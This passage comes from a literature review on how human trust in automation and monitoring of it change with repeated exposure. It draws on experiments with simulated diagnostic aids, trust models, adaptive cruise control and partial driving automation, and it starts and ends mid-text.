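The second half hour barely changes the estimated failure rate for automation like Singh's, but halves it for automation that has not yet failed. People who overlook half of the failures in automation like Singh's would underestimate its failure rate, but their estimate would still change little during the second half hour. Longer exposure could therefore matter for highly reliable systems even though longer training made no clear difference to Singh's participants.

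Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, measured the same 75 people over three sessions. Participants performed a tracking task while a signalling system that was 70% reliable helped them monitor another display. The researchers described the system to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy. Both groups looked at the monitoring task less over time. Their trust in the system's performance rose, but their trust in how it worked and in its purpose did not.

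Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) had already found that people who trusted an automated system's performance more looked at it less. The three-session result adds that both trust and looking can change as the same person continues to use a system. It also makes Bailey's decline harder to interpret. If people look less even at a system that is wrong 30% of the time, a decline over three sessions need not come from near-perfect reliability. People may be tired, or may have learned to take in the display with fewer glances.

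Sato and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure can help people adjust their trust to a system's true capability. Higher trust would be an improvement if participants had trusted the system too little at first, but the rise does not show that trust ended at the right level. Similarly, less looking does not show that participants had looked too much before. Settling either point would require the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for.

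The same group got a different result with another task. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) describes a planning experiment that compared perfect automation with three versions that were 70% reliable. Trust grew only when the automation was perfect. The two results suggest that whether trust in imperfect automation grows depends on the task, perhaps because mistakes are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. Yamani also calls the error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments unrealistically high, and outlines a new experiment on workload and readiness to intervene with highly reliable automation.

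Of these studies, Bailey's comes closest to testing whether people keep getting worse at monitoring automation that almost never fails. Participants got worse over its three sessions, but those sessions amount to only hours of use. The decline might level off in a fourth session or continue for a year.

It might also differ from person to person. Renata and Lee, in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, point out that research usually assumes trust converges over time, although the studies typically last only hours or days. They argue that on a long space mission, small early differences might instead lead to very different levels of trust. Foroughi's participants show how this could begin even for people working alone. Those who caught a failure came to trust the system less, which might lead them to check more and catch the next one too, while those who missed it came to trust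 the system more. After several months, one operator might check carefully and another hardly at all, even though the same automation had failed equally often for both.

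## Five against twenty correct diagnoses from a decision aid

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues varied whether participants saw an automated aid make five or twenty correct diagnoses before it made a wrong one. They expected longer experience of a reliable aid to make people check less and accept the wrong diagnosis more often.

The 88 participants, all engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A red alarm then came on, and someone had to identify the cause and send the matching repair order. If the order was wrong, the alarm stayed red and the participant had to control the system by hand until the right repair was complete. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every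 minute and click an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

The aid proposed a diagnosis for each fault. If the participant confirmed it, the aid also managed the repair. To check a diagnosis before confirming it, participants had to click on readings such as tank levels and gas flows, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings each diagnosis required, and the computer logged every click. They could therefore compare participants' checking with a fixed standard, as Moray and Inagaki had said researchers should do before calling anyone complacent.

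*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, describes how participants were prepared. They spent about four hours on the first day learning to diagnose faults without help, and had to pass a 45-minute test on the second. On the third day they practised briefly with the aid, which made no mistakes during practice. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis.

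Participants then worked in 30-minute blocks, each with five faults that the aid diagnosed correctly. Two groups completed one block before the critical wrong diagnosis, and two completed four. One group in each pair had also received a wrong diagnosis at the very start. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks, so nobody could guess when the session would end.

### Who accepted the wrong diagnosis

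Each group had 22 people. These are the numbers who made a commission error by confirming the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Earlier wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | 6 (27.3%) | 3 (13.6%) |
| Yes | 0 (0%) | 2 (9.1%) |

More exposure did not raise the error rate. Among people who had not experienced a failure before, errors were half as common after 20 correct diagnoses as after five, though the difference was not significant. An earlier failure mattered more, since nine of the 44 people who had not experienced one made the error (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

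The evidence for this second result is weaker than the percentages make it look. The researchers' test gave a *p*-value below 0.03, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives 0.049. One more error among the people with an earlier failure would have made the difference non-significant. Most of the benefit also came from the short sessions, where the group without an earlier failure made six errors and the other group made none. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two, a difference of one person.

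How people checked the aid's diagnoses is better evidence that the effect lasted. In the four-block sessions, people who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses. People who had not experienced one opened 92.0%, so they skipped about three times as many. The difference was significant, and the researchers found no sign that it narrowed over the two hours.

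The benefit may be limited to the kind of failure a person has experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar simulation with 24 students, one of whom they excluded. During training, the aid failed to raise the alarm for two of ten faults in one group. The other group was only warned that the aid could fail. In the 100-minute test, the aid again missed a fault, and 80% of the warned group overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%, so one failure during the test had nearly eliminated the difference.

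At the end of that test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants accepted it, with about the same rate in both groups. Missed alarms had made people watch the system more closely between alarms, but not check diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, wrong diagnoses in training led people to check diagnoses more, but not to look for faults when there was no alarm. The drivers on the Swedish test track who hit an obstacle after their car had already drifted out of its lane may be another example. If the effect of a failure is this specific, an operator who has dealt with several missed alarms over a year could still be unprepared for the first wrong diagnosis.

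### How success and failure feed back

Manzey and colleagues explain changes in trust and checking with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, each correct diagnosis raises trust, which leads people to put less effort into checking. As long as the aid remains correct, checking less has no bad consequences, so people learn to check even less. This resembles what other researchers call learned carelessness. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and leads people to check more. Manzey and colleagues expected the negative loop to be much stronger.

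Trust changed as they predicted. In the four-block sessions, people who had not seen an early failure gained trust over the first three blocks, then lost it sharply after the wrong diagnosis, ending slightly below their starting level. For those who had seen an early failure, trust was still low after five correct diagnoses and recovered slowly over the next ten. It fell again after the second failure, but by less than after the first.

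The researchers estimate that people needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The estimate is approximate because participants rated their trust only between blocks and at the end. The last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after the failure.

Trust recovered much faster in a task where the aid gave wrong advice in 10% to 30% of trials. The 75 participants in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every trial. Wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and correct advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, so about three successes made up for one failure. Because mistakes were frequent, each one may have surprised participants less. Wrong advice also lowered trust less when participants still gave the right answer, which suggests that people may learn less from a failure without consequences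 than from one that causes harm.

The data on checking fit the theory less well. If success made people careless, those without an early failure should have opened fewer of the necessary readings from block to block, but Manzey and colleagues found no significant decline. Their data support the first step of the positive loop, in which success raises trust, but not the second, in which higher trust reduces checking. After an early failure, which should start the negative loop, trust recovered but checking stayed nearly complete. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded that the effect of the failure had mostly worn off.

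The first experiment in the same paper may show how checking changes with practice. The 42 participants who had an aid used it for three 40-minute blocks. Over that time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers see this as people learning to check efficiently, though without a standard for which readings were necessary, the drop would have looked like growing complacency. They also found that people skipped more steps when a diagnosis was harder to verify, especially if the aid also carried out the repair.

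### Looking but not seeing

Near the end of the first experiment, the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 participants accepted it. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Among 14 people who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

In the computer log, people who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was correct. People who accepted it spent the same time as usual. They seemed to check the readings without taking in their meaning, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

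To test this explanation, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 people who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The fifth person knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain accepting its diagnosis. Of the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

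The answers alone would not be conclusive, because people gave them after making their decision. Someone who had just accepted the diagnosis might have filled a gap in memory with the value it implied. The timing data from the first experiment help because they come from before the decision. They suggest that people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not noticed anything odd, though the data don't show why.

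Over months of use, opening readings without taking in the values could be a more serious problem than skipping checks. An operator could do this with every required reading on every shift, and the log would still show perfect compliance. To detect it, managers would have to inject a wrong diagnosis or ask what a reading had shown. It is unknown whether the habit grows with exposure, and four people in the second experiment are far too few to tell.

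### Trust in a pasteurisation plant

The idea that trust rises and falls with each success and failure goes back to experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes the first, published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

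Lee and Moray fitted an equation that predicts trust on one trial from events on that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give its coefficients. With the products multiplied out and rounded, it is:

*T*(*t*) = 0.570 *T*(*t*−1) − 0.740 *F*(*t*) + 0.296 *F*(*t*−1) + 0.062 *P*(*t*) − 0.013 *P*(*t*−1)

Here *t* is the current trial and *t*−1 the previous one. The terms work as follows:

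- *T* is trust, from 1 to 10. People carry over 57% of their previous trust rating and adjust it in the light of what has just happened.
- *F* is the size of the fault, meaning how far the pump's output differs from its setting. It is 0 if there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for a difference of 15%, 20%, 30% or 35%. Each step lowers trust by 0.740 on the trial when the fault occurs.
- The term for the previous fault is positive because trust has already fallen. If the equation only carried over 57% of the old rating, it would also carry over 57% of the fault's effect. This term reduces that share to 17%.
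- *P* is the performance of the operator and the automation together, as a percentage of the best possible. Ten extra points raise trust by 0.62 on the same trial. The term for previous performance keeps that gain from carrying over too strongly.

Suppose that performance has been steady at 80%, so that trust has settled at 9.1. The worst kind of fault then occurs, and performance drops to 60% for one trial. The equation gives 5.19 − 2.96 + 3.72 − 1.04 = 4.9. If the pump then works again and performance returns to 80%, trust recovers like this:

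| Trial | Fault size | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80% | 9.1 |
| Fault | 4 | 60% | 4.9 |
| 1 trial later | 0 | 80% | 8.2 |
| 2 trials later | 0 | 80% | 8.6 |
| 4 trials later | 0 | 80% | 8.9 |
| 6 trials later | 0 | 80% | 9.1 |

Trust regains most of its loss in one trial and nearly all of it in six. This is much faster than in the life-support simulation, where recovery took about 20 correct diagnoses. The numbers are not directly comparable, because participants in the two experiments rated trust at different intervals and a trial in the plant is not equivalent to a fault in the capsule. The equation also predicts a trust rating of 11.4 out of 10 when performance is steady at 100%.

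For studies of long exposure, the equation's main limitation is that it takes almost no account of anything before the previous trial. Once trust has settled, it predicts the same drop whether the pump has worked for 20 trials or 2,000. Raeth and Reising report Moray's explanation that adding earlier trials did not make the equation fit the data any better, but those data covered only 60 trials in one simulated plant. In their own model of how pilots trust automation, Raeth and Reising replaced the previous trial with a weighted average of many earlier moments. They based this change on their reading of the literature and had no new data on how much pilots remember.

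Later models handle experience differently. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents trust by a Beta distribution, which depends on running totals of successes and failures. In the simplest version, where each success or failure counts once, average trust equals the chance of success under Laplace's rule. A failure after 20 successes would lower it from 95.5% to 91.3%, but a failure after 1,000 would lower it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Giving failures more weight makes both drops larger, but the second is still much smaller.

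If an operator's system fails after a year, Lee and Moray's equation therefore implies that trust will fall as steeply as it would after a day, while the Beta model implies that it will hardly change. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to introduce a failure after hundreds of successes. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) presents a newer model that switches between several linear equations, so that trust can react differently to good and bad performance. Researchers would still need data from long use to show how that difference changes over time.

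Reliance also depends on more than trust. Lee and Moray concluded in 1994 that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with the simulated plant. In the second, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias towards automatic or manual control explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. In the fourth, people monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

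Self-confidence may matter more as use continues and manual skills fade. An operator whose trust in the automation has not changed for a year might therefore come to rely on it more because taking over has begun to feel risky. This is unlikely to happen within three days.

### What two hours can rule out

Manzey's second experiment is evidence against the idea that carelessness rises steeply as soon as people start using a reliable aid. Among people who had not experienced a failure before, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the extra exposure runs from 36 percentage points fewer errors to 11 points more. A doubling of the error rate, from 27% to 55%, is therefore very unlikely. An increase of five or ten points is still possible, but reliably detecting one would take far more than 22 people per group.

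People who had seen 20 correct diagnoses rather than five had also spent more time on the task, the same problem as in Molloy and Parasuraman's comparison of early and late failures. They had also had more practice, because they had checked readings for four times as many faults. They may have become better at spotting contradictions but less inclined to look for them, so that the two effects cancelled out. To separate these effects, the researchers could have given another group the same two hours and number of faults, but had people diagnose the first 15 without the aid. That group would have had the same practice but seen the aid succeed less often.

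Other differences between experiments seem to matter more than 15 extra correct diagnoses. In the first experiment, five of the 14 people with the same type of aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. In the second, three of 22 did so after 20. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about three in four people accepted the first wrong diagnosis. The researchers used versions of the same simulation with similar students, but the training, the aids and the timing of faults varied. Given this variation, it would be unwise to compare a short study from one laboratory with a longer one from another and attribute the difference to exposure.

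Bailey and Scerbo's finding that monitoring declined with experience seems to suggest the opposite, but their participants had a different task. They had to watch displays for failures, whereas a red alarm showed Manzey's participants when to check. An alarm removes much of the need for sustained attention, so people may keep checking diagnoses long after they would have stopped watching a display without one. Bahner and colleagues measured how often people looked at readings between alarms and found no significant change over the first nine faults, but with 23 people they could have missed a gradual decline.

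The range of exposure was also narrow compared with working life. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 14% after five correct ones and 4.5% after 20, so both groups had good reason to keep checking. The experimenter had also warned them to check minutes or hours earlier, whereas an operator may have been warned a year ago.

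## Repeated drives over days and months

In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015) studied how drivers get used to adaptive cruise control and forget warnings about it over two months. The system maintains a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead while the driver steers. Fifteen drivers who had never used it read the owner's manual, then drove a test car along the same route ten times.

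Trust, acceptance and learning rose quickly, then levelled off after the fifth drive and did not decline afterwards. By the end of that drive, each driver had covered 185 km in three and a half hours. Although the study ran over a long period, at that pace all ten drives took only about seven hours, roughly what someone with a 20-minute commute each way drives in two working weeks.

### The power law of learning

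Beggiato and colleagues found that all three measures followed the power law of learning. Psychologists have mostly used this law to describe how people get faster at a task with practice. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, write it as:

*T* = *B* × *N*^(−α)

- *T* is the time a person needs for the task.
- *N* is the number of times they have done it.
- *B* is the time they need on the first attempt, when *N* is 1.
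- α is the rate of learning. The larger it is, the faster *T* falls.

Each doubling of *N* multiplies the time by the same factor, 2^(−α). If α is 0.3, the second attempt takes 19% less time than the first, and the 200th takes 19% less than the 100th, so improvement continues but takes more and more attempts. Rosenbloom and Newell discuss an experiment in which participants pressed buttons to match patterns of ten lights. Response times followed the law for more than 75,000 trials.

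Trust rises with practice and cannot go beyond the top of the rating scale. One way to adapt the law is to assume that trust approaches a final level, *L*, and that the remaining distance shrinks as a power of *N*:

Trust after drive *N* = *L* − *B* × *N*^(−α)

*B* is now the distance left after the first drive. The following example uses invented numbers, with *L* = 6 on a seven-point scale, *B* = 2 and α = 1:

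| Drive | Distance from final level | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 5.80 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 5.98 |

Trust rises by 1.6 points between the first and fifth drives, but by only 0.2 between the fifth and tenth. Suppose individual drivers' changes from the fifth drive to the tenth have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 15 drivers, the average change has a standard error of 0.8/√15, or about 0.2, so the researchers would probably miss the later rise. If trust follows a power law, trust that was reported to have "levelled off" may only have been rising too slowly for a study of this size to detect.

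Researchers also disagree about whether practice follows a power law. *Refining the Law of Practice* compared several curves for response times and found that a delayed exponential fit better in a clear majority of tasks. In an exponential curve, the remaining distance shrinks by the same proportion on every drive. If it halved each time in the example above, it would be about 0.13 after the fifth drive and almost zero after the tenth. It would be hard to tell this curve from the power law using ratings from 15 people.

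Neither curve has a term for what happens during a drive or for the time between drives. Each gives the same value after ten drives whether they span a week or a year, and whether or not the system fails during one of them.

### Limits that drivers never encountered

While trust stayed level, drivers' mental models of the system kept changing. Limits that drivers had read about but not experienced on the road tended to disappear from these models. Beggiato and colleagues explain that such knowledge lasts only if experience reactivates it, and they recommend periodic reminders.

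Suppose the manual warns that the system may overlook a motorcycle, and that this happens on one drive in 200. A driver then has a 95% chance of completing ten drives without seeing it happen. After two months, that driver may trust the system as much as after the fifth drive but no longer remember to watch for motorcycles. A single session would not reveal this forgetting, because the driver would have read the manual only about an hour earlier.

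An earlier simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013) varied what drivers knew at the start. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, describes both studies. In the simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, using the same adaptive cruise control system. One group read a correct description of the system. The second group's description left out problems that would occur, and the third group's included problems that never occurred.

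Experience brought all three groups' mental models closer to that of the correctly informed group. Trust and acceptance rose steadily among drivers with the correct description. They also rose among drivers who expected too many problems, though from a lower starting point, but kept falling among drivers whose description had left out the problems. The correctly informed drivers had met the same problems without losing trust, so surprise seems to have caused the decline.

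Participants also had a visual task to do while driving. The researchers assumed that drivers who expected trouble would do less of the task. Correctly informed drivers did less of it when a problem was likely, while drivers with the incomplete description did so only after experiencing the problem once. Those who had read about non-existent problems were already less cautious on the second drive.

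That last group was right to drop the expectation, because the problems did not exist. But drivers who have never encountered a real limit have also driven many kilometres without trouble, so experience can lead drivers to dismiss a true warning as well as a false one.

Drivers might also have forgotten the unused parts of the manual if they had not driven at all. Beggiato and colleagues could have checked this with a group that read the manual and then waited two months before answering the questions. If that group forgot just as much, time alone would explain the forgetting, and reminders would matter even for people who rarely use the system. If it forgot less, trouble-free driving would be weakening drivers' memory of the warning.

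### Failures with and without notice

Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) found in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* that trust could keep rising even after an emergency. Forty-nine people drove a 30-minute simulated commute on five consecutive days. For about 20 minutes of each trip, they could use conditional automation (SAE Level 3), which lets drivers do other things but requires them to take over when alerted. Participants brought whatever they wanted to pass the time, and more than 80% used a phone.

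The car normally gave 60 seconds' notice before returning control. On the fourth day, bad weather triggered an urgent alarm with only ten seconds' notice. Trust started at 5.4 out of 7, did not fall after the emergency, and was highest on the fifth day.

Drivers looked at the road for about a third of the automated period on Monday, but less than a fifth by Friday. Conditional automation does not require constant monitoring, so this was not complacency in the usual sense. Drivers also got better at taking over during the week. On the first day, cars drifted more than two metres from the centre of the lane on average, and had not returned to it ten seconds later. On the last two days, they stayed within the lane. Some of this improvement may have come from drivers getting used to the simulator.

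The emergency was consistent with what the drivers knew about the car. The instructions had said that they might have to resume control "given appropriate notice", and the car gave a little notice. As in Beggiato's simulator experiment, a problem that drivers knew about in advance did not reduce their trust.

Two simulator experiments in Munich, published in 2026, tested partial automation (SAE Level 2), which steers and keeps distance while the driver must supervise. Both included a failure without warning. Participants drove a 25-minute city commute five times, with one or two days between drives. In the first experiment, the car handled everything correctly until near the end of the fifth drive. In the second, it also encountered five situations per drive that it could not handle, and each time it issued a takeover request four seconds before switching off.

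In both experiments, the fifth drive included a construction barrier in the car's lane, with a 10 km/h speed limit sign 50 metres before it. The car did not respond to the sign or the barrier, and the display still showed the system as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had just under six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

| Outcome | No earlier limits | Five announced limits per drive |
|---|---|---|
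| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced announced limits reacted significantly faster and trusted the car less. There were too few collisions and near-collisions to show a reliable difference. The researchers also ran the two experiments several months apart with separately recruited participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the faster reactions suggest that taking over regularly can prepare drivers for an unannounced failure. Bahner and colleagues had found a much narrower benefit in their process-control simulation, where experience of missed alarms did not make people check diagnoses more thoroughly.

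No driver in the Munich experiments encountered the barrier on the first drive, so the experiments cannot show whether four trouble-free drives made drivers slower to react or whether they would have reacted just as slowly at the start. Ratings and eye movements are the only evidence of change from drive to drive.

The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20%. However, a monitoring system may have prevented a larger change by warning them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any half minute. In the first experiment, long glances away seemed to become more common over the first four drives, though the researchers did not test this statistically. On the fifth drive the glances became shorter again, perhaps because participants knew it was the last session and expected something to happen. A study with a known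 end date may therefore make participants seem more careful than usual just when researchers test them.

### Trust between drives

Beggiato and colleagues measured trust after each drive but not before the next one, so their curve cannot show whether trust fell between drives. The Munich researchers measured it before and after each drive. On average, trust rose slightly during a drive and fell slightly during the break that followed. Both changes became smaller over the first four drives.

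In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues examined how trust changed over a one-week break. Twenty-five people supervised a simulated car with partial automation in two sessions of about 45 minutes each. They rated their trust after a tutorial, at the end of the first session, and at the start of the second. Trust rose during the first session for 17 people, 12 of whom lost trust over the following week. It fell during the first session for seven people, six of whom gained trust over the week. The changes during the session and the break were negatively correlated (−0.57). Hunter and colleagues concluded that people forget some of the trust or distrust they acquire.

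But random variation in the ratings could produce almost the same result. If the three ratings are *A*, *B* and *C*, the change during the session is *B* − *A* and the change during the break is *C* − *B*. If someone happens to give an unusually high rating at *B*, the first change will be too large and the second too small, even if their trust stayed the same. If nobody's trust changed and all three ratings contained independent random errors of equal variance, the expected correlation between the two changes would be −0.5, which is well within the study's 95% confidence interval of −0.79 to −0.23.

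The same random errors would make the two changes go in opposite directions for two-thirds of people, or 16 of the 24 whose trust changed during the first session. Hunter and colleagues observed 18. People may really have forgotten some of their trust, but this analysis cannot show it. The researchers could have avoided the problem by asking for two separate ratings at the end of the first session and using one to calculate each change.

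The averages from Munich are better evidence because random errors largely cancel out across a group. They suggest a small loss over one or two days. Hunter and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hartwich et al. (2019) in which trust did not change significantly over eight weeks. The automation in that experiment had worked perfectly, and people gave the second rating just before riding in a real automated car instead of a simulator. The size of the loss may therefore depend on what people remember about the system as well as on the length of the break.

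### Six months with a new car

A test car on a fixed route is also different from a car that someone owns. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) worked with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, on *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*. They followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and 37 of them completed the six-month study.

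Owners took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three traffic situations in which they had to predict what the car would do. Eight of the 23 questions were about what the system does, and 15 were about its limits. Owners also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers on a four-point scale, and the researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

| Week | Correct on functions | Correct on limits | Correct overall | Confidence |
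|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

The overall improvement was about one and a half more correct answers out of 23. It was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), and the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about one percentage point worse to 14 percentage points better. Most owners already understood the system's functions, so nearly all of the gain was in their knowledge of its limits. That knowledge stopped improving after about the first month, when a third of the answers about limits were still wrong. Confidence increased significantly and was still rising at the end of the study.

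AAA's press release *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) lists some of the remaining false beliefs. Owners thought that adaptive cruise control would react to stationary objects such as construction cones, steer to keep the car in its lane, or work in all weather. A driver who expects it to react to stationary objects may not brake for a roadworks barrier.

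These owners and Beggiato's drivers started with different knowledge, which may explain why the owners learned about limits while Beggiato's drivers forgot them. Beggiato's drivers had just read the manual and could forget limits they did not encounter on the road. Many of the new owners knew little about the limits and could learn from the ones they encountered. In both cases, drivers may have ended up knowing mainly what they had experienced. Carney and colleagues could not establish why some owners improved and others did not.

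They then sorted the owners into four groups by their knowledge and confidence in the final test:

| Group at week 24 | Owners | Correct | Change in correct answers since week 1 | Change in confidence since week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High knowledge, confident | 10 | 90.5% | +15.2 points | +19.2 points |
| High knowledge, less confident | 8 | 87.5% | +25.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Low knowledge, confident | 12 | 67.0% | −3.6 points | +18.5 points |
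| Low knowledge, less confident | 7 | 51.6% | −11.2 points | +8.9 points |

The 12 confident owners with low knowledge are the most worrying. They knew no more than at the start but had become almost as confident as the best-informed group. AAA called them a "small" group in its press release, although they were about a third of the owners and the largest of the four groups.

The changes in knowledge need more caution because the researchers formed the groups from the final scores. Anyone who happened to do badly on the last test was more likely to be placed in a low-knowledge group and to appear to have got worse, while anyone who guessed well was more likely to appear to have improved. This exaggerates the difference between the groups' progress. The rise in confidence among the 12 owners is harder to explain this way, since average confidence rose across the whole sample.

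At the end of the six months, 27 owners drove a simulator in which adaptive cruise control failed to respond to several hazards. Their test scores did not predict how quickly they reacted. Carney and colleagues compared them with people from an earlier study who had received either very little training or a short but extensive introduction. The owners' knowledge was between that of the two groups. When the system ignored a slow motorcycle, the group given the extensive introduction reacted significantly faster than the owners. When the car ahead drifted towards the edge of its lane and the system stopped detecting it, the owners reacted about as fast as that group.

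A short course therefore taught people more about the system than six months of ownership did, at least in tests soon after the course. The trained group did not return after six months, so some of its advantage might have faded, just as Beggiato's drivers forgot the parts of the manual they had not used. The owners did not drive the simulator at the start, so it is impossible to say whether their reactions had improved.

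### Are five drives enough?

Beggiato's result suggests that five sessions may be enough to study average trust among drivers who know the system's limits, use a reliable system and keep to one route. The Munich results support this, as trust there changed little after the first few drives. In the study by Large and colleagues, however, trust was highest on the fifth and last day, so it may still have been rising.

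Other aspects of adaptive cruise control use can take longer to settle. *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads* (2015) reports that experience changed how much drivers used the system on urban roads and how often they chose the shortest following distance there. The researchers concluded that how long people need to master the system's functions can vary with road type. The new owners' confidence was still increasing after four months.

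Stable trust can also be misplaced. In a ten-day simulator study, *Designer Driving*, Kazi et al. gave 15 drivers adaptive cruise control that was 100%, 50% or 0% reliable, depending on their group. Trust rose over time in the group with the fully reliable system, but drivers' ratings did not match the reliability they experienced. With only about five drivers per group, the study is too small to show how large the mismatch usually is.

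Trust may also poorly predict what a driver will do when the system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 drivers, including experienced users, and found that users' mental models affected how they reacted to a failure, but trust did not. If trust is a poor predictor, the fading knowledge in Beggiato's study matters more for safety than the stable trust, and five drives are too few to measure that fading.

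More drives on the same route would help only if they brought new situations. If a problem occurs on one drive in 200, a driver has about a 2% chance of encountering it in five drives. Someone who makes 250 trips in six months still has a 29% chance of never encountering it. Researchers can shorten the wait by adding rare events. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* describes an experiment with four simulator sessions about a week apart, in which one group encountered only routine events and the other encountered rare ones as well. This design keeps the number of sessions equal while changing what drivers can learn from them.

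Simulated commutes also leave out many of the distractions drivers face in daily life. In field trials on public roads, drivers became more distracted over several weeks of using partial automation.

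## Weeks of partial automation on public roads

In field trials, researchers record what drivers do with their eyes and hands while partial automation is on, because they cannot safely make the automation fail on a public road to see whether the driver notices. These recordings can show drivers becoming more distracted over weeks of use, but they cannot establish complacency, because nobody has worked out how much attention a given stretch of highway requires.

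### Four weeks with a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, has run several such trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It announced early results in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Twenty volunteers each borrowed a car for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. At first, automation made little or no difference to drivers' attention. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement with Pilot Assist as at the start.

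IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo video and had all of it recoded. The researchers also dropped the Evoque drivers, whose video had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected data, the ten Volvo drivers became more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) published the corrected analysis in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They defined disengagement as using electronics in a way that occupies the eyes and hands, or taking both hands off the steering wheel. Adjusting the centre console counted as disengagement, but eating with a hand on the wheel did not.

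In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these ten drivers as group A and added ten more as group B and nine as group C. A journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed in 2025. Because group A is the 2021 drivers, only groups B and C could independently replicate the original result.

All 29 drivers received about 90 minutes of training and then used a Volvo S90 as they would their own car. The analysis covered highway driving above 25 mph and compared the first two weeks with the last two. This time the main measure of distraction included eating, drinking, grooming and reaching for objects as well as using electronics. The researchers analysed hands-off driving separately.

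| Group | Weeks | Pilot Assist use per driver | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 10 min | 5.7% | 12.1% |
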